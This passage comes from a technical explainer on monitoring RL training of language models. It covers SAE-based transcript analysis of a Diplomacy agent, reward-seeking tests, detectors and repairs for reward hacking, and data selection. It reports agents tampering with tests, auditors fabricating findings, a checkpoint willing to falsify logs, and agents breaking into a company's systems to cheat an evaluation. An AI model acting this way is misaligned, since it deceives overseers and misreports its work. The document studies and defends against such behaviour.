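| Rising | Rising | Continuing | Continue, since the model may be gaining ability |
| Rising | Flat | Continuing | Continue only if the added reliability is worth more than a cheaper fix |
| Flat | Falling | Continuing | Stop and consider an earlier checkpoint |
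| Flat | Flat | Levelled off | Stop, or change the data if many problems remain unsolved |

If pass@1 rises during post-training while pass@256 falls, the better checkpoint depends on how people will use the model. A chatbot that gives one answer may do better with the later checkpoint, while a system that generates hundreds of candidate programs and tests them all may do better with the earlier one.

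Before changing the data, the team should test the model separately on each skill that the unsolved problems require. If the model has the skills but can't combine them, it needs easier combinations to practise on. If it lacks one, Qu recommends teaching that skill first, with SFT or further training on suitable text.

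## Reading thousands of training transcripts for changes in behaviour

Accuracy, format and pass@k measure only what a team has thought to measure. A model can also pick up unexpected habits, which usually show up in its transcripts, the written records of rollouts that include the model's reasoning, its commands and the replies it received. But there can be too much text for a person to read. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied two training runs that produced 6,400 transcripts of roughly 50,000 tokens each, which would take one person about eight working years to read. The researchers searched the transcripts both with SAE features and with summaries by language models, then tested whether the resulting hypotheses helped anyone recognise how the model had changed.

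### Training a model to play Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a major power, compete for territory. In the full-press version, they also negotiate in ordinary language and may break their promises. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open model with 235 billion parameters, to play it. The model used tools to read the board, send messages, keep a diary, submit orders and end a phase of the game. Training cost about $30,000.

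Each run had 25 steps. At every step the model played eight groups of 16 games, and GRPO compared the games within a group. (The researchers' version subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation.) One run improved steadily and the other stopped improving. The reward had several parts:

- 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) gained, and the same amount off for each one lost
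- 0.2 points for each centre above the starting number
- 0.02 points for each message sent in a movement phase, and −0.05 for messages in other phases
- −0.1 points for each malformed tool call

Fifty messages thus earned as much as one captured centre, before the bonus for position. The researchers also used no KL penalty.

### Tagging the text with another model's features

Yan and colleagues did not look inside Qwen. They fed the transcripts to Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters and published SAEs, and used its features as tags for the text. These features describe what Qwen wrote, and reveal nothing directly about how Qwen computed it. The advantage is that a team can use this method when it has no access to the activations of the model it is training. The main analysis covered 900 transcripts from the successful run, 36 from each step:

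1. Split each transcript into overlapping spans of 1,024 tokens, run them through Gemma and record up to 100 of the most active features on each token, out of about 262,000.
2. Keep only the activations on text that the agent wrote, leaving out its instructions and the replies from tools.
3. Reduce each feature to one number per transcript, such as its total activation or whether it fired at all.
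4. Calculate how strongly that number correlates with the training step.
5. Have a language model describe the most correlated features and rate how interesting each one is from 1 to 5. Discard those below 3 and group the rest by the behaviour they seem to capture.

One of the correlations is Spearman's, which compares ranks. If a feature's totals at five successive steps are 0, 2, 1, 4 and 9, their ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5, and the correlation with the step number is 0.9. It detects any fairly steady rise, however large or small. About 60% of the features correlated positively with the training step, perhaps because the agent wrote more later in training, so a weak positive correlation is not worth much attention.

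Grouping the features mattered a great deal. A feature for royal titles looks trivial by itself, but together with related features for Napoleon and empire, it showed that the agent had started to play the game as an emperor. Each feature has a number for every transcript, so the researchers could also date the change to step 13, when the features for empire and royal titles jumped. Simple counts of related keywords changed in much the same way.

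### Summarising the same games

For the second method, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each transcript in about 10,000 tokens, then condensed the 36 summaries from each step into a single summary of about the same length. This reduced about 1.8 million tokens of transcript per step to about 10,000, so only striking habits would remain. Claude Opus 4.5 then read the resulting 50 summaries, which covered both runs, and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

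The summaries revealed changes that span a whole game, such as more attacks on Germany, riskier openings and fewer early defeats. The SAE features instead picked up local habits: ultimatums, formal pacts, sudden self-corrections ("Wait") and the imperial persona. They also showed the agent writing more often in French, Italian and other languages, and producing more garbled text. Neither change was part of the reward. A team would especially want to know about the garbled text, since it could be an early sign that training is damaging the model.

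Some features pointed to faults in the game environment. One group fired when the agent struggled with tool-call syntax, which could mean the agent was confused or the system was rejecting valid calls. The paper describes these bugs only briefly. It also lists one hypothesis that trouble with tool syntax increased over training and another that tool errors decreased, so the features were useful mainly as a reason to inspect the environment.

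### Whether the hypotheses helped a judge

Plausible hypotheses about a training run are easy to generate, so Yan and colleagues tested theirs. They took pairs of 250-token excerpts, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and asked language models from three families which excerpt came later, first without a hypothesis and then with one. Without a hypothesis, the models hardly agreed with one another. The hypothesis that the agent increasingly corrected its own reasoning raised accuracy by 53 percentage points, and the hypothesis about the imperial persona raised it by 47.

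The researchers also ran two studies with people. In one, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses on whether each was worth exploring further and whether it was clear enough to apply to new examples. They did not know which method had produced each hypothesis. In the other, 32 volunteers did the same early-or-late task as the language models.

| Source of hypotheses | Helped the AI judges | Experts: worth exploring | Experts: clear | Helped volunteers |
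|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single SAE features | 9 of 20 | 63% | 72% | Not tested |
| Grouped SAE features | 26 of 29 | 85% | 83% | 7 of 12 |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 90% | 86% | 1 of 6 |

The result of 26 out of 29 is weaker evidence of a change in behaviour than it looks. For each pair, the researchers usually chose one excerpt because the feature was active in it and drew the other at random. Suppose the agent uses a phrase in 5% of excerpts throughout training. If the late excerpt always contains the phrase and the early one contains it 5% of the time, a judge told that the phrase becomes more common will be right about 97% of the time, even though nothing changed. The test therefore shows mainly that the judges could recognise the behaviour from its description. The evidence that the behaviour grew comes from the correlation with the training step.

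Yan and colleagues also drew both excerpts at random. Accuracy then rose by an average of 8.3 points for the summaries' hypotheses and 7.0 for the features, close to the averages with selected excerpts. This makes the direction of the result more credible, but the gains are modest. The counts in the table also seem to use a loose standard. The single-feature and summary examples that the paper highlights have p-values between 0.07 and 0.75, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

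### Hypotheses that experts liked and volunteers could not use

The experts rated the hypotheses from the summaries highest, but only one of the six that volunteers tried helped them pick the later excerpt. Without a hypothesis, volunteers picked correctly 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing. They were right every time when told that the agent increasingly divided the map into "my territory" and "your domain", but 25% of the time when told that it increasingly used diplomacy to hide planned attacks.

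Deception of this kind is hard to see in 250 tokens, because a reader has to compare a promise with a later move. Other hypotheses failed because the behaviour was rare and did not appear in either excerpt. Hypotheses that described a decrease may also have confused people. All three scored between 0% and 25%, which could happen if volunteers chose the excerpt that contained the behaviour, forgetting that it indicated the earlier excerpt.

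With 277 responses spread over 18 hypotheses, each score has a margin of error of roughly 25 points or more, so the paper's warning that some hypotheses may harm understanding is less certain for any particular hypothesis. The contrast with the expert ratings is still informative. Experts judged whether an idea deserved a closer look, which is a reasonable test of a summary. Before changing its reward or data because of such an idea, a team should check whether someone can recognise the behaviour in new transcripts that include enough context to show it.

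### An earlier warning and a better prompt

Yan and colleagues next tested whether they could have used the features to detect that the second run was failing. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9. At each step, the researchers fitted a classifier to 20 SAE features to predict which run a transcript came from. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random transcript from one run above a random transcript from the other, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was above 0.8 from step 6, three steps before the rewards diverged.

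Most of this signal came from one feature, linked to the tool that ends a phase of the game. The model in the successful run learned to use the tool properly and the other did not. A team that noticed this at step 6 could have stopped the failing run and looked for the cause. However, the researchers already knew which run had failed, and with only two runs, any lasting difference between them would let a classifier tell them apart. Someone monitoring a live run would have to judge which differences matter. Counting how often the agent ended a phase would probably have given the same warning, but the team would have had to think of tracking it.

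They also tested whether describing the learned behaviours in a prompt would help a Qwen3 model that had never trained on the game. The model played France in 20 games, ten with the standard prompt and ten with a longer one. The longer prompt described ten behaviours from the successful run, such as building coalitions and issuing ultimatums, and gave three example messages for each. The average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, which the paper reports as a gain of 14.2%.

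The paper gives a p-value of 0.006 for this gain, but that figure seems to have been calculated for twice as many games. If the published spreads (2.24 and 8.06) are standard deviations, ten games per prompt give a t statistic of 2.06 and a p-value between 0.05 and 0.07. Twenty games per prompt would give the published t of 2.91. The experiment also didn't test an equally long prompt of unrelated advice, so some of the gain may have come from having example messages at all. Although the paper credits the grouped SAE features, two of the ten behaviours, the focus on Germany and the risky openings, match hypotheses from the summaries. The experiment suggests a low-effort way to reuse what a long run has found, and a team could settle whether it works with a few dozen more games.

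### A habit that spread without a reward

Late in the successful run, the agent began sending duplicate messages, which earned 0.02 points each. More surprisingly, it also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Two SAE features tracked these habits, and a text search for duplicates confirmed both. Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that earn no reward.

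The model may have generalised from duplicating messages to duplicating diary entries. Or the two habits may have tended to occur in the same games, in which case GRPO would have reinforced both, because it assigns the same advantage to everything in a game. Giving credit only to the tokens that earned the reward would fix the problem if the second explanation is right, but might not if the first is.

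Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal account of why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning and which training pressures are responsible. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, developed it with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They say that arguments about how training produces misaligned traits are mostly qualitative, and that measuring the pressures would let people compare and test those arguments. They report that experiments across several reinforcement learning pipelines and models confirmed the framework.

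A much older result about reweighted probabilities, independent of Apollo's framework, gives a feel for what measuring a pressure involves. Suppose that an update multiplies the probability of each rollout by exp(η · A) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here A is the rollout's advantage and η is a small step size. The share of rollouts with a given trait then changes by approximately

change in share ≈ η · Cov(T, A)

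T is 1 if a rollout has the trait and 0 otherwise. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when rollouts with the trait tend to have higher advantages. Because the advantages in a group average to zero, the covariance equals the average of T × A over the group.

Take eight games that are identical in outcome, except that four contain ten extra duplicate messages, worth 0.2 points. The group's mean reward is 0.1 points higher as a result, so these four games have an advantage of +0.1 and the others have −0.1. Duplicate diary entries appear in three of the four games with duplicate messages and in one of the other four:

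| Trait | Games with the trait | Sum of their advantages | Covariance | Share after one update (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate messages | 4 of 8 | +0.4 | 0.050 | 50% → 55% |
| Duplicate diary entries | 4 of 8 | 3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.2 | 0.025 | 50% → 52.5% |

The diary habit grows half as fast as the message habit, even though it adds nothing to the reward. If duplicate diary entries had appeared in two games of each kind, their covariance with the advantage would have been zero. Any growth would then need another explanation, most obviously generalisation. The formula can't capture generalisation because it treats each rollout's probability as separately adjustable, whereas a real update changes weights that all rollouts share.

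Yan and colleagues show that the two habits rose together over training, which fits both explanations. A team with the saved transcripts could calculate the covariance between the trait and the reward within each group, and check whether it was large enough to explain the diary entries. GRPO has already computed the rewards, so the team would only need a way to detect the trait in each transcript.

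### Counting strategies in 81,000 transcripts

Summaries of summaries tend to lose rare behaviour and give no counts. Another approach is to summarise each transcript once, group the summaries and count each group. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, did this at Anthropic with 81,000 transcripts. They were training Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor, a model that questions another model (the target) to find concerning behaviour. In most of the training, the target's instructions gave it a hidden behaviour.

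Two of the rewards they tried led to reward hacking. One depended on how concerning the auditor's findings seemed, and the other on a yes-or-no verdict about the planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A third reward, from a judge that compared two investigations of the same target, worked better. The training also had to include targets with nothing to find, to keep false alarms rare.

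To see how the auditors' methods differed, Rosu and Wang had a small model describe the strategy in each transcript in one paragraph. They converted the paragraphs into numerical representations of their meaning, clustered them and named each cluster by what set it apart. They sorted the resulting 14 types of strategy into five categories. The best auditor had learned to run controlled experiments, varying its questions and treating the target's answers as data. The auditor trained on the yes-or-no reward had become aggressive and manipulative. The one rewarded for concerning findings pressed its targets for confessions or failed outright.

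These descriptions are more useful than a low score because they suggest what is wrong with each reward. A team could also plot the share of transcripts in each category over training and notice before the final evaluation that confessions obtained under pressure were becoming common. However, the method finds only what the paragraphs mention, and a model asked to describe an auditor's strategy would probably leave out garbled text or duplicate notes. Rosu and Wang also knew that two of their rewards had failed, so the exercise shows that clustering can describe known reward hacking but is weaker evidence that it would discover unknown cases.

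### When the transcripts look the same

Some changes don't show in ordinary transcripts. A model disposed to do what its developers intended and a model disposed to do whatever the grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second disposition reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, because a model can cheat out of narrow habit without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model may behave well as long as good behaviour is rewarded.

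A model's reasoning occasionally shows that it is trying to please the grader. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of metadata indicated that the grader preferred even ones. A late checkpoint reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4. But a model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down, and it may distrust anything a tester puts in its prompt. The researchers, from Apollo and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, papers and textbooks that describe what graders prefer.

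If the model then changes its behaviour, it might be following the grader, or it might have inferred that users want the same thing. To separate these, the documents set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python language) while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

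grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is +30 points in favour of the grader. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Over the run, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow, while gaps between other authorities stayed small. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports the upward trend for some of the coding and alignment tasks. In the alignment tasks, the documents described graders that reward either honesty or finishing the task by any means. The late checkpoint's willingness to break a promise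 or falsify a log depended heavily on which grader it had learned about, while the early checkpoint's did not. A good score on an honesty test may therefore mean only that the model believes honesty is rewarded.

The researchers tested the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Three other versions, each trained to flatter a particular authority, showed the largest gaps in favour of that authority on short programming tasks. A single gap seems hard to interpret, since even the unmodified model had a gap of 33 points. A change between checkpoints that received the same documents is more informative.

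The o3 result has not carried over to the first open model tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project by a LessWrong user published on 4 December 2026, compared Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. The model and its training both differed from o3's, so this does not refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the assumption that RLVR generally produces reward-seeking. Anyone can check the finding, because the code, training documents and outputs are public.

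RLVR did make Olmo mention more often that it may be taking a test. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that such remarks were rare in pre-training, became more common with SFT, almost disappeared with DPO and rose again with RLVR. About three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled their frequency in the 32-billion-parameter model. Noticing a test is different from acting to please whoever grades it, as Højmark and colleagues also stress, so the two findings on Olmo are compatible.

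### Comparing matched tasks

A model may also do worse work on some tasks without saying so. A single abandoned solution looks much like an honest failure, so the difference becomes clear only over many attempts. A team that suspects a pattern can give the model the same coding tasks under two descriptions, such as safety work and capabilities work, and compare how many it completes under each.

If the model completes 20% of the graded items under one description and 15% under the other, the team needs about 900 independent graded items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The team also has to guess which descriptions to compare, and reading or clustering transcripts can suggest candidates.

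If the gap appears only at later checkpoints, reinforcement learning may have accidentally rewarded the model for withholding effort. The team could test whether doing so correlated with higher rewards within groups, as duplicate diary entries might have in Diplomacy. That would require labelling the training transcripts for withheld effort, which is difficult when each case looks like an honest failure.

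## Finding reward hacking and faulty training environments

A model that hacks its reward appears to have succeeded, unlike one that withholds effort, which appears to have tried and failed. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the grader tests it on only two lists, [1, 2, 3] and [4, 9]. A function that returns the last number passes both tests, and so does one that rewrites the test file to accept any answer.

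GRPO rewards these shortcuts like real solutions and reinforces them most when real solutions are rare. If one rollout in a group of eight cheats and the other seven fail, the cheating rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. If six of the others solve the task properly and one fails, its advantage is only +0.38. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

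The reward curve can't show whether a model is solving tasks or cheating. A rise from 0.3 to 0.6 could mean that the model now solves 55% of tasks and cheats on 5%, or that it solves 10% and cheats on 50%. Lu and colleagues at Tencent trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 256 software projects with exploitable graders. Hacking stayed rare for 50 steps, then rose sharply, and in the last ten steps 66% of rollouts were hacks. After 40,960 training rollouts, the model's rate of real solutions on 120 new tasks had barely changed, from 9.1% to 9.5%. The researchers had first fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included 3,000 examples of cheating, so an ordinary model might take longer to find the shortcuts.

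### Faults in training environments

An environment is everything a model works with during a task, including the files, tools, tests and grader. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents and lists faults that its developers found before they added defences. In 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, agents read the project's version history, which can contain the official fix, and in 2.4% to 19.4% they edited the test files. In another 2.5% of cases, the grader itself applied the official fix, so the reward did not depend on the agent's work.

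Inspecting environments before training doesn't catch every fault. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes merged across 114 environment repositories during the training run, even though the environments had been audited in advance. One public environment included the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another contained problems whose statements were empty, and 982 tasks in a third lacked programs they needed.

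Graders can also reject correct work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from a well-known coding benchmark, which found this problem in at least 59.4% of them. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since the audit sampled hard tasks. Such a task produces only zero-variance groups until a rollout finds a way to cheat, and after that it rewards only cheating.

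Comparing several attempts at the same task can reveal both kinds of fault. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent examines all four attempts alongside the problem statement, the tests and the official solution. If the coding agent interprets the statement differently in two attempts and only one passes, the tests may require something that is not in the statement.

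### Goodfire's signal for cheating

In its September 2026 study, Goodfire looked for signs of cheating in the model's activations using a difference-in-means direction computed from simple synthetic code examples. Such a direction could reflect cheating or something incidental to the examples, such as shorter code or more mentions of the word "test".

To interpret the direction, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that activate it most strongly. One passage is about manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during a speed test. Another describes an image-translation program that hid information in its output to reconstruct the original later. Neither passage contains code, so the direction seems to respond to a general idea of gaming a measure. Goodfire also associates it with avoiding detection.

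This is good evidence against a trivial explanation such as code length. However, both passages describe cheating by someone or something else, so the signal might also appear when an agent reads about an exploit or repairs one. The study's main claim is that models "know" when they are reward hacking, but the passages show only that the model represents the concept, not that the representation influences its behaviour.

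Goodfire also trained probes to detect the signal. It reports that the probes catch cases that a language model misses when reading the agent's written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data.

### How common reward hacking is

Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of rollouts across three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three agent benchmarks. The behaviours included recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently.

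These figures depend heavily on the definition. An agent that wonders what the hidden tests contain and then writes a sound solution has done nothing a user would object to. Copying a solution from memory breaks the instructions and makes a benchmark score misleading, but the copied code may work well. Copying also requires the model to have seen the solution before, which is likely for public benchmarks and unlikely for problems a team has just written. The 96% figure therefore doesn't mean that a model tampered with its tests in nearly every rollout, or that a team should expect the same rate in its own training run.

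Other measurements are much lower, though each covers a different behaviour:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tentatively reports cheating rates of about 10% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, on a benchmark that tempts models to cheat. In one environment, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a behavioural test cut its rate from 34% to 7%.
- Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.
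- Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts by Qwen3-8B when the prompt did not invite them and the test file was read-only.

A team should therefore write down what counts as hacking and estimate the rate in its own environments before it relies on a detector.

### Probes compared with language-model judges

Jiang and colleagues, working independently of Goodfire, give detailed figures on accuracy and cost. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, using prompts that permitted shortcuts. They labelled most of the attempts with GPT-5.4 and the rest with a rule. Their main probe computes a score for every token from the activations at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores, so a brief act of cheating in a long response can still produce a high score. The AUC in the table compares cheating and honest attempts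 at the same problem.

| Detector | AUC | Extra tokens processed | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe | 0.987 | 0 | 3.2 ms |
| Simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0 | 1.2 ms |
| Several probes plus file features | 0.997 | 0 | 8.4 ms |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 0.785 | 1,140 | 35.7 ms |

The combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts while flagging 1% of honest attempts. The judge was a weak 8-billion-parameter model, so the comparison makes the probes look better than they would against a stronger judge. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 5,021 examples from several datasets. The best was right 93% of the time and wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest responses, while the worst wrongly flagged 35%. For the four strongest models with complete results, the share of hacks caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower in long tasks with tools.

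Long transcripts are also expensive to judge. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the evaluator METR spent roughly $400,000 on language models to analyse the 1,300 or so transcripts and many files the agents left behind. A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the model has already computed. In a training experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a probe added 0.1 seconds to a step of about 107 seconds.

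The table also shows that a simple check of the final files worked almost as well as the probe. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, argues that the hacks that emerge during reinforcement learning are often low-effort and obvious from the output. A team should therefore start with simple checks, such as whether the agent changed a test file. Probes are more promising for shortcuts that leave no obvious trace, and for catching a hack before the agent finishes it. The main probe already had an AUC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through the final response.

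The choice of training labels matters as much as the type of detector. When the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful hacks detected those well but mostly ranked attempted hacks below honest work, with AUCs from 0.13 to 0.65. Training on all attempts raised these AUCs to at least 0.95. A team that wants to discourage cheating needs to detect failed attempts too, since similar attempts may succeed later in the run.

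Probe generalisation is less certain than Goodfire's summary suggests. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, AUC for detecting it fell to between 0.76 and 0.82. On a different set of programming problems, one probe scored 0.917, but the main one scored only 0.634. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a probe to detect invented facts in biographies. It caught 68% of cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. So a team needs labelled rollouts from its own run to know how well a probe works there.

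### False alarms in 100,000 rollouts

Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts. How far a team can trust its flags depends on how common hacking is:

| Out of 100,000 rollouts | If 50% are hacks | If 1% are hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Hacks flagged | 45,000 | 900 |
| Honest rollouts flagged | 2,500 | 4,950 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 94.7% | 15.4% |

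At the lower rate, more than five in six flags are false. Reducing the false-positive rate to 1% would leave 990 false flags, and just under half of all flags would be correct.

A successful defence also makes hacking rarer, so a larger share of its flags are false. Lu and colleagues tried a language-model judge that read only the code and removed the reward from anything it flagged. Hacking nearly disappeared, but the judge wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions, so it ended up penalising roughly 86 valid solutions for every hack it caught.

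A second, slower check can remove most false alarms. In the 1% case, a judge would read only the 5,850 flagged rollouts, about 6% of the total. If it recognises 90% of the hacks and wrongly confirms 2.2% of the honest rollouts, it confirms 810 hacks and about 109 honest rollouts, so 88% of the confirmed flags are correct. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but both may flag an unusual but honest solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of this kind for unauthorised access to outside systems. A first scan reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious.

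### Deciding what to do about a flag

Goodfire proposes pausing a run to stop a hack in progress, and using flags to find broken environments and impossible tasks so that a team can fix them before training continues. It describes the effect of these measures on training as a subject of ongoing research. Lu and colleagues have already tested several responses with a different detector, which checks what the code does. For example, it looks for edits to protected tests and reruns each solution without access to stored answers. All the responses to flags in this table used it:

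| Response to a flag | Hacks during training | Hacks on new tasks | New tasks solved in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| Remove the task | 44.6% | 89.4% | 21.7% |
| Drop the rollout | 0.2% | 0.1% | 40.0% |
| Give the rollout no reward | 0.1% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Repair the environment | 0.3% | 0.2% | 44.2% |
| Repair it and similar ones | 0.1% | 0% | 46.7% |

To repair a faulty environment, a 32-billion-parameter model proposes a change, such as hiding an exposed answer file. The system accepts the change only if the task description and scored tests remain intact, the flagged rollout now fails, and a known good solution still passes. These conditions also protect against false alarms, because a repair should not make an honest rollout fail while the good solution passes, as long as the tests treat all correct solutions alike. The detector raised 448 false alarms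 in two runs, and the system rejected every resulting repair.

Repairing an environment changes which rollouts GRPO reinforces. In a group of eight rollouts with one real solution, three hacks and four failures, the real solution and the hacks each get an advantage of +1.00 before the repair. After it, the same real solution would get +2.65 and the hacks −0.38. Repairing environments only before training fixed just 9 of the 256, because the starting model had not yet found most of the shortcuts.

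The evidence that repairing rollouts works better than dropping them is weaker than the evidence that it works better than doing nothing. Repair led to 56 of 120 tasks solved, compared with 48 for dropping, and each method seems to have had only one training run. The experiments also don't show that a probe could trigger useful repairs. A probe can indicate that a rollout looks like cheating, but the repair model needs information about how the cheating worked.

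**Removing the task.** Lu and colleagues removed each task after a single flag, which left five of the 256 tasks by step 55. With 16 honest solutions per task and a 5% false-positive rate, a sound task has a 56% chance of being falsely flagged at least once each time it comes up. Requiring four flags would reduce that chance to 0.7%. If half the rollouts were hacks, a detector that catches 90% of them would still reach four flags 98% of the time. These figures again assume independent errors, so someone should check a task before deleting it.

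Removing tasks that really are impossible should help in principle, because cheating is the only way to earn reward on them. However, Jiang and colleagues added problems with wrong expected answers to one set of runs and saw no increase in cheating on sound problems. Cheating accounted for 82% of passing solutions with the impossible problems and 85% without them. An effect could be easier to see in an ordinary run, because their prompt permitted shortcuts and cheating was already very common.

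**Dropping the rollout** keeps a detected hack from being reinforced, but hacks the detector misses still earn full reward. It worked well for Lu and colleagues, whose detector missed very little. Wong and colleagues tested it with less complete detectors, on a coding task where the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Dropping rollouts flagged by a probe prevented the model from learning to disguise its activations, which is a risk when the probe's score is used as a reward. The model still learned hacks the probe could not recognise. With language-model judges instead of a probe, dropping rollouts had no advantage over a penalty.

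In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine what the model learns from flagged rollouts to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models, this also removed some hacks that the detector had missed.

A team can also reduce hacking by including easier problems, which doesn't require a detector. In Wong and colleagues' experiments without monitoring, all runs hacked on problems that the starting model solved 20% of the time, while 60% of runs hacked on problems that it solved 49% of the time.

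**Pausing the run.** None of these experiments tests a pause, but Lu and colleagues show that the timing of a response matters. When repairs took effect 20 steps after detection, hacking on new tasks stayed at 0.3%. When they began repairs on a model that had already learned to cheat, hacking in the repaired training environments fell from 88% to zero within two steps. But on new tasks with unrepaired graders, the model still cheated in 86% of rollouts after 80 more steps of training.

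## Choosing and ordering training problems from the model's internal activity

After a team has repaired or removed the faulty problems, it may still have a hundred thousand left. It has to decide which to train on, in what order, and which to group into a batch, the set of problems used for a single update. Most teams decide by difficulty. They use the dataset's difficulty labels, or they measure the model's pass rate on each problem and favour those it solves about half the time, because the model usually learns most from those.

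A difficulty label from another model may not match how hard a problem is for the model being trained, and a precise pass rate takes many rollouts. Neither measures whether 500 equally difficult problems all teach the same thing. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to make all three decisions. Its method, SAERL, is the most complete attempt so far to plan reinforcement learning data from a model's internal activity.

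### Two descriptions of each problem

Jing and colleagues worked with DeepMath-103K, a set of 103,022 mathematics problems with solutions. SAERL describes each problem in two ways.

The gradient representation estimates how training on a problem would change a model. A small model attempts the problem eight times. For each token it writes, the researchers calculate the gradient, which is the direction the training objective pushes the activation. They measure how far the gradient points along each SAE feature, keep the 128 largest values, and average over tokens and attempts. They then keep the 256 features with the strongest signal across the dataset and drop the signs, which leaves 256 numbers that measure how strongly the problem pushes each feature, whether up or down.

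The activation representation records which features are active on the problem and its solution. It contains 960 averages and maxima of SAE features, plus 26 simple measures such as length and the share of digits.

The gradients come from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the activations from Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers then used the resulting plan to train Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. So part of the description always comes from a model other than the one being trained, even though the paper's title is about how the model thinks.

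### Choosing the problems

SAERL goes through the problems from the strongest gradient to the weakest, skipping any problem whose gradient is too similar to that of one it has already kept. Similarity is the cosine between the two lists of feature values, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no features in common.

Here are four invented problems, with three features instead of 256 and a similarity limit of 0.9:

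| Problem | Attempts solved | Gradient on three features | Strength | Similarity to A | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: area of a triangle | 3 of 8 | (3, 4, 0) | 5.0 | – | Keep |
| B: area of another triangle | 5 of 8 | (2, 3, 0) | 3.6 | 0.998 | Drop |
| C: counting divisors | 2 of 8 | (0, 1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.36 | Keep |
| D: a hard integral | 0 of 8 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | – | Keep |

The similarity of A and B is (3 × 2 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 3.606) = 0.998, so training on B would mostly repeat training on A. The small model never solves D, so D is a zero-variance group and has no gradient. A separate rule still keeps every problem of this kind, because a larger or better-trained model may learn from it later. SAERL drops problems that the small model solves in all eight attempts. On DeepMath, the procedure kept 44,510 problems, about 43%.

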